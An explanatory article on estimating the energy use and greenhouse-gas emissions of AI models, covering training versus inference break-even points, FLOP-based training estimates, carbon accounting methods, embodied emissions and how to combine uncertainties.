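Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, calculated this for four sizes of BLOOMz, a family of open language models. They estimated training energy from the developers' logs and measured inference on a server with A100 GPUs. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the calculation runs as follows:

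1. Training the original model used 51,686 kWh.
2. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, added 7,571 kWh, for a total of 59,257 kWh.
3. An average request used 0.0001 kWh, or 0.1 Wh.
4. Dividing the total by the energy per request gives about 593 million requests.

The smallest version, with 560 million parameters, broke even at 205 million.

These numbers depend heavily on how the team ran the models. BLOOMz-7B wrote only one or two tokens when it classified a text or answered a question, and about ten when it summarised one. Longer answers would use more energy and lower the break-even point. But the server handled one request at a time, and the measurements included the idle power of its other seven GPUs, both of which raised the energy per request. The resulting 0.1 Wh (360 J) is nearly four times what Chung and colleagues measured on the GPU for a 627-token chat answer from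 Qwen 3 32B in full batches. A busy service could therefore need far more than 593 million requests to break even.

Luccioni and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT, with ten million users a day making one query each, would use more energy on inference than on training within weeks or months. At that rate, it would receive 593 million requests in 59 days. But 593 million is the break-even point for a much smaller model. A larger model needs more energy both to train and to run, so its break-even point could be higher or lower.

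*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a more recent and more complete account of training. It covers Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. The final training runs for the 32B models used about 1,520 MWh for Instruct and 1,613 MWh for Think, including energy used by the whole server and the data centre. Most of that energy went into training the base model that both versions share.

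The energy that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 32B, a model of about the same size, gives a rough idea of the break-even points. Multiplying it by 2.09, Morrison and colleagues' factor for converting GPU energy to data-centre energy, gives 0.055 Wh for a chat answer and 1.27 Wh for a long reasoning answer. Instruct would break even after about 28 billion requests and Think after 1.3 billion. A service with a billion requests a day would pass either point in under a month. At a million requests a day, Think would take three and a half years and Instruct about 75.

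The result also depends on what counts as training. Excluding the time spent generating training data, 82% of the GPU time that went into building Olmo 3 was used for experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings rather than final runs. Including this work and the data generation raises the model family's total from 1.9 to 12.3 GWh. Final runs seem to be a small share for commercial developers too, since Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that they account for only 10–23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. Training can therefore account for most of the energy used by a model that few people use, but this is unlikely for a popular chatbot.

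### Inference's share of AI energy

Companies have occasionally published the split between training and inference for all their models together:

| Company | Period | Inference share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2019 | 80–90% | Machine-learning workload |
| Amazon Web Services | 2019 | 90% | Demand for machine learning in the cloud |
| Google | 2019–2021 | About 60% | Machine-learning energy |
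| Meta | 2021 | About one third | Machine-learning carbon footprint |

The first two figures come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), and the Meta figure comes from *Power Hungry Processing*. They measure different things. Meta's total includes data storage, which lowers inference's share, and a share of workload or demand may differ from a share of energy.

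Google's figure is the most useful here because it describes energy. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They included research and development as well as finished products, and the split between training and inference was about the same each year. They probably slightly overcounted the energy used for inference on CPUs, because some of the software they tracked also does other work.

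All four figures predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) cites sources from 2024 and 2025 for the claim that inference may account for over 90% of computing for language models. That is again a share of computing rather than energy, and no AI company appears to have published a recent split of energy use between training and inference.

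Reasoning models also make training energy harder to separate from inference energy. In the last stage of training Olmo 3 Think, the model writes practice answers, a program checks them, and the developers' software adjusts the weights accordingly. Writing these answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, took 87% of the energy used to turn the 32B base model into Think. The GPUs do the same work as in a chat service, but the energy counts as training.

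### Predicting energy per answer

A larger model generally needs more energy both to train and to run, so training energy gives some indication of inference energy. But from the smallest BLOOMz model to the largest, training and fine-tuning energy grew 5.4-fold, while energy per request grew only 1.9-fold. Scaling up the smallest model's energy per request in proportion to training energy would have overestimated the largest model's figure almost threefold.

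Training energy can even rank models from different families in the wrong order for inference. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, took 86 MWh to train, while its chatbot Meena, with 2.6 billion, took 232 MWh. Both models use all their parameters at inference, so T5 would normally need more arithmetic for an answer of the same length, although it took much less energy to train.

The usual formula for the operations in training shows why this happens:

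training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula for inference has no term for training tokens. Once training ends, the model has a fixed number of weights, and the GPU does the same work with them whether the developer trained the model for a week or a year.

Training energy can differ greatly between models that do similar amounts of arithmetic per token at inference. Meta reports 184,320 GPU-hours on A100s to train Llama 2 7B and 1.46 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 8B. At rated power, that is about 74 MWh for Llama 2 7B and 1,020 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B, or 14 times as much, mainly because Meta trained the older model on about 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion. But Llama 3.1 8B does less than a fifth more arithmetic per token when it answers. Its KV cache is also only a quarter as large per token, so it may well use less energy than Llama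 2 7B in long conversations with full batches.

Two models of the same size show a similar gap. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's reported training emissions as 291 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Llama 2 70B and 1,900 tonnes for Llama 3 70B. Differences in how clean the electricity was could explain some of this gap, but most of it comes from longer training.

Training energy also doesn't show how long a model's answers will be. Turning the Olmo 3 32B base model into Think took 17 times as much energy as turning it into Instruct, but Think's total training energy, including the shared base, was only 6% higher. A model that reasons at length can use many times as much energy per answer as one that doesn't. Switching a model's thinking mode on or off changes neither its weights nor its training energy, but in Yang and Armour's tests, turning it on multiplied energy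 use by about 3.7 on average.

More training can even reduce a model's lifetime energy. Training a small model on more text improves its answers, which may allow it to replace a larger one. Suppose that two models answer equally well (the numbers are invented):

| | Large model | Small model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy (MWh) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Energy per answer (Wh) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
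| Total after 1 billion answers (MWh) | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Total after 10 billion answers (MWh) | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The small model saves 0.3 Wh per answer, so it makes up for the extra 1,000 MWh of training after about 3.3 billion answers. For a service that gives more answers than that, choosing the model that took less energy to train would use more energy in total.

Patterson and colleagues (2021) make the same point using shares. If training takes 10% of a model's lifetime energy and inference 90%, doubling the training energy while cutting inference energy by 20% reduces the total by 8%. With this split, any cut in inference energy of more than about 11% would justify doubling the training energy.

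### Estimating training energy from computation

Developers rarely publish training energy figures for the models people use. In May 2025, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, checked the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Only one model's developer had released environmental data directly, and the developers of three more had published enough for outsiders to estimate it. Outsiders have to guess even the inputs to the calculation for the other 16.

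With good inputs, the method works well. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, and Patterson and colleagues calculated its energy from figures that OpenAI supplied:

1. Each V100 GPU ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the job took about 3.5 million GPU-hours.
2. Each GPU, with its share of the server, drew 330 W, which gives about 1,170 MWh.
3. The data centre's PUE was 1.10, so the total was 1,287 MWh.

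The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a rated power of 300 W. Those figures, with the same PUE, give only about 230 MWh, less than a fifth of the better estimate. Training estimates, like inference estimates, therefore need to assume a realistic share of peak FLOP/s.

That share is easier to guess for training because the GPUs repeat nearly the same compute-bound work for weeks, with large batches and no users to wait for. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang and colleagues assume 35% of peak for an A100 and 45% for an H100. During decode, the share is usually much lower and varies widely with batch size. Applying the training share to chat would therefore make most energy estimates far too low.

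Standard calculators also give reasonable estimates of training emissions. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared estimates from two calculators with their own emissions figures for several models. The ML Emissions Calculator gave 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures, and Green Algorithms gave 0.91 to 2.42 times. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about the electricity supply.

### How one estimate came out 88 times too high

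The best-known failure concerns an architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate models to find a better design. Google researchers had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, a translation model. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search used 656 MWh and caused 284 tonnes of emissions, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

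Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, put the true figures at 7.5 MWh and 3.2 tonnes. The estimate for emissions was 88 times too high for two main reasons:

- Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search trained full-size models on eight GPUs at once. It actually used a smaller model and an eighth of the batch size, on one chip. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high.
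- They assumed ordinary GPUs in an average US data centre. Google's own chips did about 3.3 times as much of this work per joule, and its data centre had less overhead. Together, these differences account for a further factor of nearly five.

The original paper's results table lists 32,623 hours on Google's chips, almost the same as the 32,633 hours that Google later confirmed. But Google hadn't published the chips' power, so Strubell and colleagues left the chips' energy use blank and estimated it for GPUs instead. At the 208 W that Google measured for each chip, and with the data centre's PUE of 1.10, the 32,623 hours give 7.5 MWh. The mistake came from converting the work to GPUs with too little information about what each training step involved.

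Many readers then made a larger mistake by treating the search's emissions as those from training one model. According to Patterson and colleagues, training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer caused 2.4 kg of emissions, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes. Developers run a search once and can spread its energy use over every model that uses the design. When Google trained Meena, using the design saved about 15 times the energy that the search had used.

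Even so, the "five cars" figure would be too low for many recent models. Luccioni and colleagues note that Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the disputed estimate. So the error in the 2019 figure is not evidence that training large models uses little energy today.

### Estimating thousands of models at once

*Hugging Carbon* applies the FLOP method to 5,227 models with over 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Wang and colleagues use a developer's own energy or emissions figure where they can find one. Otherwise, the basic calculation is:

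emissions = training FLOPs / realistic FLOP/s × power × overheads × carbon intensity

The overheads cover the rest of the server, the data centre and time lost to delays. If the developer discloses the FLOPs but not the hardware, the team uses a formula fitted to models with better data. If the developer discloses only the parameter count, the team uses another fitted formula to estimate emissions from that count. This second formula would give nearly the same estimate for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, although their reported emissions differ 6.5-fold.

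The total is about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 40%. To check individual results, the team compared its estimates with disclosed emissions for 292 models. The median error was 32% after the team dropped the most extreme errors, and 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The estimate was 8% too low for Llama 3.1 405B and 47% too low for Llama 3 70B.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. Developers often calculate their own figures from GPU-hours and rated power, as Meta did, so an estimate can agree with a disclosed figure because both rest on similar assumptions. A second test is more revealing. The team took models with good data, hid part of it and estimated the emissions again:

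| Information kept | Median error | Error exceeded by one estimate in ten |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs and type of GPU | 57% | 120% |
| Parameter count and type of GPU | 99% | 192% |

An error of 120% means an estimate is 2.2 times the true value. Wang and colleagues describe these errors as factors of about 1.2 and 2, which understates them. An estimate of zero always has an error of 100%, so a median error of 99% means the parameter count alone is a very poor guide to a single model's training emissions. The method gives a usable rough figure when the FLOPs are known, but only for training.

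### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act could make training figures more common. Annex XI of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If they don't know the consumption, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. Estimates like those in *Hugging Carbon* could therefore meet the requirement.

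The annex doesn't specify whether energy consumption means training, inference or both. In practice, the EU's documentation form settles this, because it covers energy use only for training. So even a complete form wouldn't give regulators a measured energy per answer. The form also requires an operation count for inference, which would be more useful than training energy for estimating the energy per answer, but regulators would still need to know the hardware and batch size.

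### Spreading training energy over requests

Training energy does belong in an estimate of a model's total energy use. To include it in a figure for one request, Kim and colleagues suggest dividing it by the number of requests the model will serve over its life:

lifetime energy per request = inference energy per request + training energy / expected requests

The result depends mostly on the expected number. The table uses the earlier estimate of 1.27 Wh for a reasoning answer from Olmo 3 32B Think. The last column replaces the energy of the model's final training runs with the 12.3 GWh for developing the whole family, in which case the requests should include those to all of its models:

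| Expected requests | Training energy per request (Wh) | Training share, final runs only | Training share, whole family's development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 16 | 93% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 56% | 91% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 11% | 49% |
| 100 billion | 0.016 | 1% | 9% |

A developer can't know in advance how many requests a model will serve, and for an open model nobody can count them afterwards, because users run their own copies. By November 2023, people had downloaded BLOOMz-7B about 606,000 times. It would have reached its break-even point if each download had led to about 980 requests, but the actual number per download may have ranged from none to millions.

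Image generation has the same problem. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* estimates that the Stable Diffusion website produced 150 million images in its first year. The three training phases listed in the study used about 62 MWh in total, or 0.41 Wh per image. That is over four times the GPU energy that Iyengar and colleagues measured for a 20-step image from Stable Diffusion 2. But the estimate assumes that half of all visits led to a request. If every visit did, the training energy per image would halve, and counting images made on people's own computers would reduce it further.

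Models built on the same base also need a rule for dividing its training energy between them. If Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct were each assigned all of their base model's energy, adding their totals would count 1,515 MWh twice. Splitting that energy in proportion to each model's expected requests avoids the double counting, but Think's share then depends on how many requests Instruct is expected to receive.

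Whether an estimate should include training energy depends on its purpose. A company comparing the lifetime impact of two services should include it, along with the manufacture of the hardware. A user deciding whether to send one more prompt should leave it out, because the developer has already used that energy and the prompt adds only to inference energy.

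## From energy to emissions, and how uncertain the result is

An answer's emissions depend on the energy it uses and the electricity supply. The median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 Wh, and its emissions can be calculated as anywhere from 0.03 to 0.16 grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The whole range comes from differences in the source of the electricity and the accounting rules.

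### The formula

emissions = IT energy × PUE × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions

IT energy is the energy the computing equipment uses, including the host and any idle servers, and PUE adds the building's overhead. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in gCO2e per kWh. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of hardware and buildings.

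Many published energy figures already include PUE, so it is easy to apply it twice by mistake. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, for example, includes its own PUE of 1.09. Multiplying that figure by 1.45, the default PUE that Sustainable AI Group uses, would give 0.35 Wh and overstate the prompt's energy by 45%. Dividing by 1.09 first gives 0.32 Wh, which is what the same prompt would use in a data center with a PUE of 1.45.

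Carbon intensity usually affects emissions far more than PUE does. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists published training estimates for two language models of about the same size. GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh and caused 552 tonnes of emissions. BLOOM, trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear, used 433 MWh and caused 24.7 tonnes. GPT-3 used three times as much energy but caused 22 times the emissions, because the carbon intensity of its electricity was about 429 g/kWh, compared with about 57 g/kWh for BLOOM.

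Carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between US regions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. A provider may run the same model in several data centres and send each request to whichever has spare capacity, so customers often can't tell which grid powered their requests.

### Average and marginal carbon intensity

A grid's average carbon intensity is its total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Its marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions for each extra unit of demand.

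Suppose a grid supplies 100 GWh a day (the numbers are invented). Wind and nuclear plants generate 60 GWh with almost no emissions, and gas plants generate 40 GWh at 450 g/kWh. The grid's average intensity is 180 g/kWh. If a new data centre needs another 1 GWh and only the gas plants can raise their output, the marginal intensity is 450 g/kWh.

This is a short-run marginal rate, which assumes that the set of power plants stays the same. If demand stays high for years, companies build new plants to meet it, and a long-run marginal rate includes those plants. If half of the new supply came from wind and half from gas, the long-run rate would be 225 g/kWh.

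The average rate is used to assign a service its share of the grid's emissions. It suits annual reports because all customers' shares add up to what the grid emitted, 18,000 tonnes a day in this example. Applying the short-run marginal rate to every customer would give 45,000 tonnes.

A marginal rate shows how much emissions would change if people sent more prompts or a company built another data centre, so it is useful for making decisions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that long-run rates may be better in theory for AI, since data centres are now large enough to influence which power plants companies build. But few people use these rates, and experts disagree about how to calculate them. They also depend on a forecast of future construction, which nobody can check by measurement. The white paper therefore treats long-run rates as optional and recommends standard company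 accounting for the main figures.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which divides emissions into three scopes. As Kim and colleagues explain, Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own equipment, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including the manufacture of its hardware. The electricity for a chatbot is usually Scope 2 for the company that runs the data centre and Scope 3 for a business that pays to use the chatbot.

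Since 2015, the protocol has required companies that have contracts for specific electricity to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways:

- **Location-based** accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company operates. It answers the question of how much the local grid emits to supply this much electricity.
- **Market-based** accounting uses the emissions of the electricity that the company has chosen to buy, through a long-term contract with a wind farm, for example, or by buying renewable energy certificates. It answers the question of how clean the company's purchases are.

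Location-based and market-based figures can be very different. Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 g/kWh. Its purchases of carbon-free energy reduced this by 251 g/kWh, to a market-based figure of 94 g/kWh.

Location-based accounting reflects the grid that a data centre relies on and treats all companies on that grid alike, so it gives a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm elsewhere. Market-based accounting gives that credit, which encourages companies to buy clean power. However, a certificate doesn't prove that the purchase led to new clean generation, or that the power was available when and where the data centre needed it.

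A provider could also assign all its clean power purchases to one prominent product and report almost no emissions for it, without buying any more. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends dividing the purchases among services in proportion to their electricity use. Google avoids the problem for Gemini by applying one average figure for all its data centres.

### One prompt, four results

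The table applies four carbon intensities to the same 0.24 Wh. The last two columns include the 0.010 g that Google adds for hardware and direct emissions:

| Electricity | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions from electricity (g) | Total (g) | Hardware and direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 30% |
| Google, location-based | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 11% |
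| Example grid | 380 | 0.091 | 0.101 | 10% |
| On-site gas | 640 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 6% |

Google's published figure of 0.03 g is the rounded total in the first row. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* calculates it from the previous year's market-based carbon intensity. Location-based accounting would make the figure almost three times as high. The 0.010 g combines Scope 1 emissions with the embodied emissions of the AI chips, CPUs and memory. The paper doesn't separate the two, so embodied emissions account for at most 30% of the total.

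The accounting method also affects how much progress Google can report. Total emissions for the median prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, while energy fell 33-fold. Part of the difference comes from the market-based carbon intensity, which fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 g/kWh. The location-based intensity fell by only 6%, from 366 to 345 g/kWh, so most of the drop in market-based intensity came from Google's clean-energy purchases.

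The 640 g/kWh in the last row is the default that Sustainable AI Group uses for data centres with their own gas generators. Such data centres may become common. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity will have on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it from natural gas. Grid averages exclude this electricity because it never passes through the grid. If the operator owns the generators, their emissions normally count as Scope 1, so a report that gives only Scope 2 emissions would leave them out.

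An emissions figure is hard to interpret without an energy figure. Google's paper cites a life-cycle study by the French company Mistral AI, which gives 1.14 g for a 400-token answer, about 35 times Google's total. That would correspond to about 3 Wh of electricity on the example grid, but 20 Wh on a grid as clean as BLOOM's. The emissions figure alone doesn't show how much of the difference from Google's total comes from energy use, the grid, the hardware or the accounting method.

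### The dispute over hourly matching

Market-based accounting currently lets companies match their purchases of clean electricity to their consumption over a whole year. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 1 MW and buys 24 MWh a day from a solar farm that generates a steady 3 MW for eight hours. The purchases equal the consumption, so the reported emissions are zero. But the data centre uses only 8 MWh during those eight hours. If the other 16 MWh comes from a supply that emits 400 g/kWh, hourly matching would give emissions of 6.4 tonnes a day, or 267 g for each kilowatt-hour the data centre uses.

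GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to require large organisations to match their electricity use with clean power purchases hour by hour. The clean power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the user. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and companies without hourly data could use standard daily patterns of consumption. For electricity their purchases don't cover, companies would use the average carbon intensity of power that nobody else has claimed or, if that isn't available, the carbon intensity of fossil fuels.

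The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents said the market-based method already describes what a company buys, so it needs no physical link between a power plant and a data centre. They also feared stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters replied that matching by time and place would direct money to new clean plants where the grid needs them. Some also wanted to count only purchases from newer projects.

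In July 2026, the protocol's standards board asked for more work on several versions of market-based reporting instead of approving the proposal. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that month that a second consultation would follow later in the year, with the new standard due in 2027. Until then, the 2015 guidance applies. The GHG Protocol is also developing separate rules for reporting how a company's actions change the grid's emissions, which is closer to what marginal rates measure. Companies would report those results outside their main emissions total.

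Hourly data may become common before the new standard arrives. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the SBTi, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation in each hour. Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*), but the 94 g/kWh used in its Gemini figure is still an annual average.

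### Embodied emissions

Manufacturers cause most embodied emissions before a server answers its first request, so each answer needs a share of them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EcoServe*, assign the share by time:

embodied share = embodied emissions of the hardware × running time / hardware lifetime

Suppose that making a server caused 2,000 kg of emissions and the server lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. Each hour then accounts for 57 g. If the server gives 10,000 answers an hour, each answer's share is 0.0057 g. (The emissions and the number of answers are invented.)

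Each answer's share of the embodied emissions depends on the server's assumed lifetime. Li and colleagues use four years in one example, while Amazon's cloud business assumes six years for its server racks, which would cut the share to 0.0038 g. If the server is idle for half its life, the formula assigns only half of the embodied emissions to answers. Dividing by the hours of actual work would assign all of them and, with a four-year lifetime, raise the share to 0.0114 g.

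A server's host system can account for more of its embodied emissions than its GPUs, even though the GPUs use most of the electricity. In the cloud servers that Li and colleagues modelled, host systems made up over half of the embodied emissions, mainly because of their memory, storage and circuit boards. Li and colleagues estimate embodied emissions of about 0.29 kg per gigabyte of ordinary server memory. At that rate, the 2,000 GB in the server that Kocher and colleagues tested would account for about 580 kg, although that memory drew only about 12 W. The fast memory on the server's four H100s would account for less than 100 kg.

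These estimates are rough because manufacturers publish little data. For solid-state drives, Li and colleagues use 0.11 kg per gigabyte but cite academic surveys that give 0.16 kg.

Embodied emissions stay the same wherever the server runs, so they make up a larger share of the total on a clean grid. If all of Google's 0.010 g were embodied, making the hardware would cause more emissions than running it on electricity with a carbon intensity below about 42 g/kWh.

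Researchers disagree about what share of AI's emissions is embodied. Kim and colleagues report that, according to many studies, most of AI's emissions come from running the hardware. Li and colleagues cite reports by large cloud companies in which embodied emissions exceed half of the total when the companies use renewable energy. Both can be right, because the embodied share depends on the carbon intensity of the electricity and on the accounting method. A company that buys enough certificates to report zero market-based emissions has only embodied and direct emissions left to report, even if its data centres run on a coal-heavy grid.

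When electricity is clean, replacing working hardware with more efficient hardware may save fewer emissions than manufacturing the replacement adds. Li and colleagues suggest keeping host systems longer and upgrading GPUs selectively, since newer GPUs bring most of the energy savings.

### Errors, real differences and choices

Published ranges often combine three things that need different treatment.

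Measurement and estimation errors are differences between a reported value and the true one, and better data reduces them. For example, a GPU's power sensor may read 5% too high, or an outsider may guess the wrong batch size.

Energy use also varies from request to request. A long reasoning answer can use more than 20 times as much energy as a short chat answer. Better meters and more data would measure this variation more precisely but wouldn't reduce it, so even a very accurate average can be far from the energy a single request uses.

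Differences that come from the choice of boundary or accounting method are not errors. Google's figures of 94 and 345 g/kWh are both correct, but they measure different things, so the true value doesn't lie somewhere between them. The same applies to including or leaving out training, and to using average or marginal carbon intensity.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares three ways of estimating emissions for a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading AI model. Spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes, token counts give 3.7–5.4 tonnes, and data from the provider gives 3.2–4.5 tonnes. The spending method gives a much higher figure because the company pays a premium price and so gets less computing per dollar than the industry average. For a cheap or subsidised service, the same method could give too low a figure.

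### Combining errors

When a result comes from multiplying several quantities, and their errors are small and independent, the relative errors combine in quadrature:

relative error of the result = √(r1² + r2² + r3² + ...)

If the IT energy is uncertain by 5%, the PUE by 3% and the carbon intensity by 10%, and these errors are independent, the emissions estimate is uncertain by √(25 + 9 + 100), or about 12%. This is less than their sum of 18% because independent errors rarely all shift the estimate in the same direction.

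Embodied emissions are added to the emissions from electricity, so the two errors combine in grams instead of percentages. Suppose the 0.010 g of embodied emissions in the Gemini example is uncertain by half, or 0.005 g. On the example grid, a 12% error in the emissions from electricity is 0.011 g. The two errors combine to 0.012 g, so the uncertainty about hardware adds little to the total error. With Google's market-based figure, the electricity error is 0.003 g, and the hardware error is larger.

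The percentage rule doesn't work for large errors. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction might be half or double the true value, and no single percentage describes both. The same rule works if the user replaces each percentage with the logarithm of the factor:

ln F = √((ln f1)² + (ln f2)² + (ln f3)² + ...)

Suppose an outsider estimates that a closed chatbot uses 0.24 Wh per answer, including the building, on the 380 g/kWh grid. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 for the average length of an answer, 1.2 for the host and idle servers, 1.1 for the PUE and 2 for the batch size:

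| Source of error | Factor | (ln f)² |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 1.3 | 0.069 |
| Host and idle servers | 1.2 | 0.033 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 0.009 |
| Batch size | 2 | 0.480 |
| Combined | 2.2 | 0.592 |

The square root of 0.592 is 0.769, and e^0.769 is about 2.2. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 0.09 g by 2.2 gives a range of roughly 0.04 to 0.20 g.

Batch size accounts for 81% of the sum in the last column. Learning it exactly would reduce the combined factor from 2.2 to 1.4, while eliminating the other three errors would only reduce it to 2. An outsider with limited time should therefore look for evidence about the batch size before looking for a better value for the PUE.

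The uncertainty factors must all use the same confidence level. If each gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, the combined range does too, at least approximately. Mixing a cautious range for one input with a narrow one for another makes the result hard to interpret. The errors must also be independent. If all four were in the same direction, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3.4 (1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 2). When inputs depend on each other or have skewed distributions, a simulation that draws thousands of combinations of values is safer than the formula.

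### Multiplying by billions of prompts

Averaging over many requests nearly eliminates some uncertainties, such as the variation caused by unusually long or short answers. If the energy of individual requests has a standard deviation as large as the mean, the average of 10,000 randomly chosen requests has a standard error of 1% of the mean.

An error that affects every request in the same way doesn't average out over many requests. If the outsider in the example assumes a batch size that doubles the energy estimate for one prompt, the total for a billion prompts is also twice as high as it should be. A billion prompts at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 MWh and cause about 91 tonnes of emissions, but the range would still be a factor of 2.2 either way, or about 42 to 197 tonnes. Using a median in place of a mean also causes this kind of error.

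Wang and colleagues estimate the total emissions from training 5,227 open models, with an uncertainty of 40%. If the models had caused similar emissions and each estimate had an independent error of 100%, the total would be uncertain by only about 1.4%. The uncertainty is larger partly because a few very large models dominate the total, so errors cancel out less. The estimates also share assumptions about hardware and electricity, and adding more models doesn't cancel out errors in those assumptions.

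Shared errors cancel when a researcher compares two models under the same conditions. If both run in the same data centre, a wrong carbon intensity changes their emissions from electricity by the same percentage, so the error doesn't affect their ratio. The researcher can therefore be fairly sure that one model causes half the emissions of another, even if either figure could be off by a factor of two.

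### How to report a range

A useful report gives energy and emissions separately, so that readers can apply the carbon intensity of their own grid. It states the type of request, the measurement boundary, and whether the figure is a mean or a median. It also gives both location-based and market-based results. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that even customers report both, although the GHG Protocol hasn't formally extended market-based accounting to their Scope 3 emissions. The white paper also recommends listing training emissions separately, because there is no agreed way to divide them among requests.

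Google could then state its result as "The median Gemini text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, including idle machines and building overhead. At 2024 carbon intensities, its electricity caused 0.08 g of emissions by the location-based method and 0.02 g by the market-based method. Hardware and direct emissions added 0.01 g." A complete statement would also include the mean, the spread between requests and the measurement error.

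The range should cover only errors. For the closed chatbot, the report should give 0.09 g, with a likely range of 0.04 to 0.20 g on the 380 g/kWh grid, and name batch size as the main cause of the uncertainty. It should state variation between requests separately, for example as the values for the middle 90% of requests. Different accounting methods should have separate rows, each with its own range. Merging the chatbot's range with everything from Google's market-based electricity to on-site gas would widen it to 0.01 to 0.33 g, and readers couldn't tell how much of that came from missing information and how much from a choice they could make themselves.
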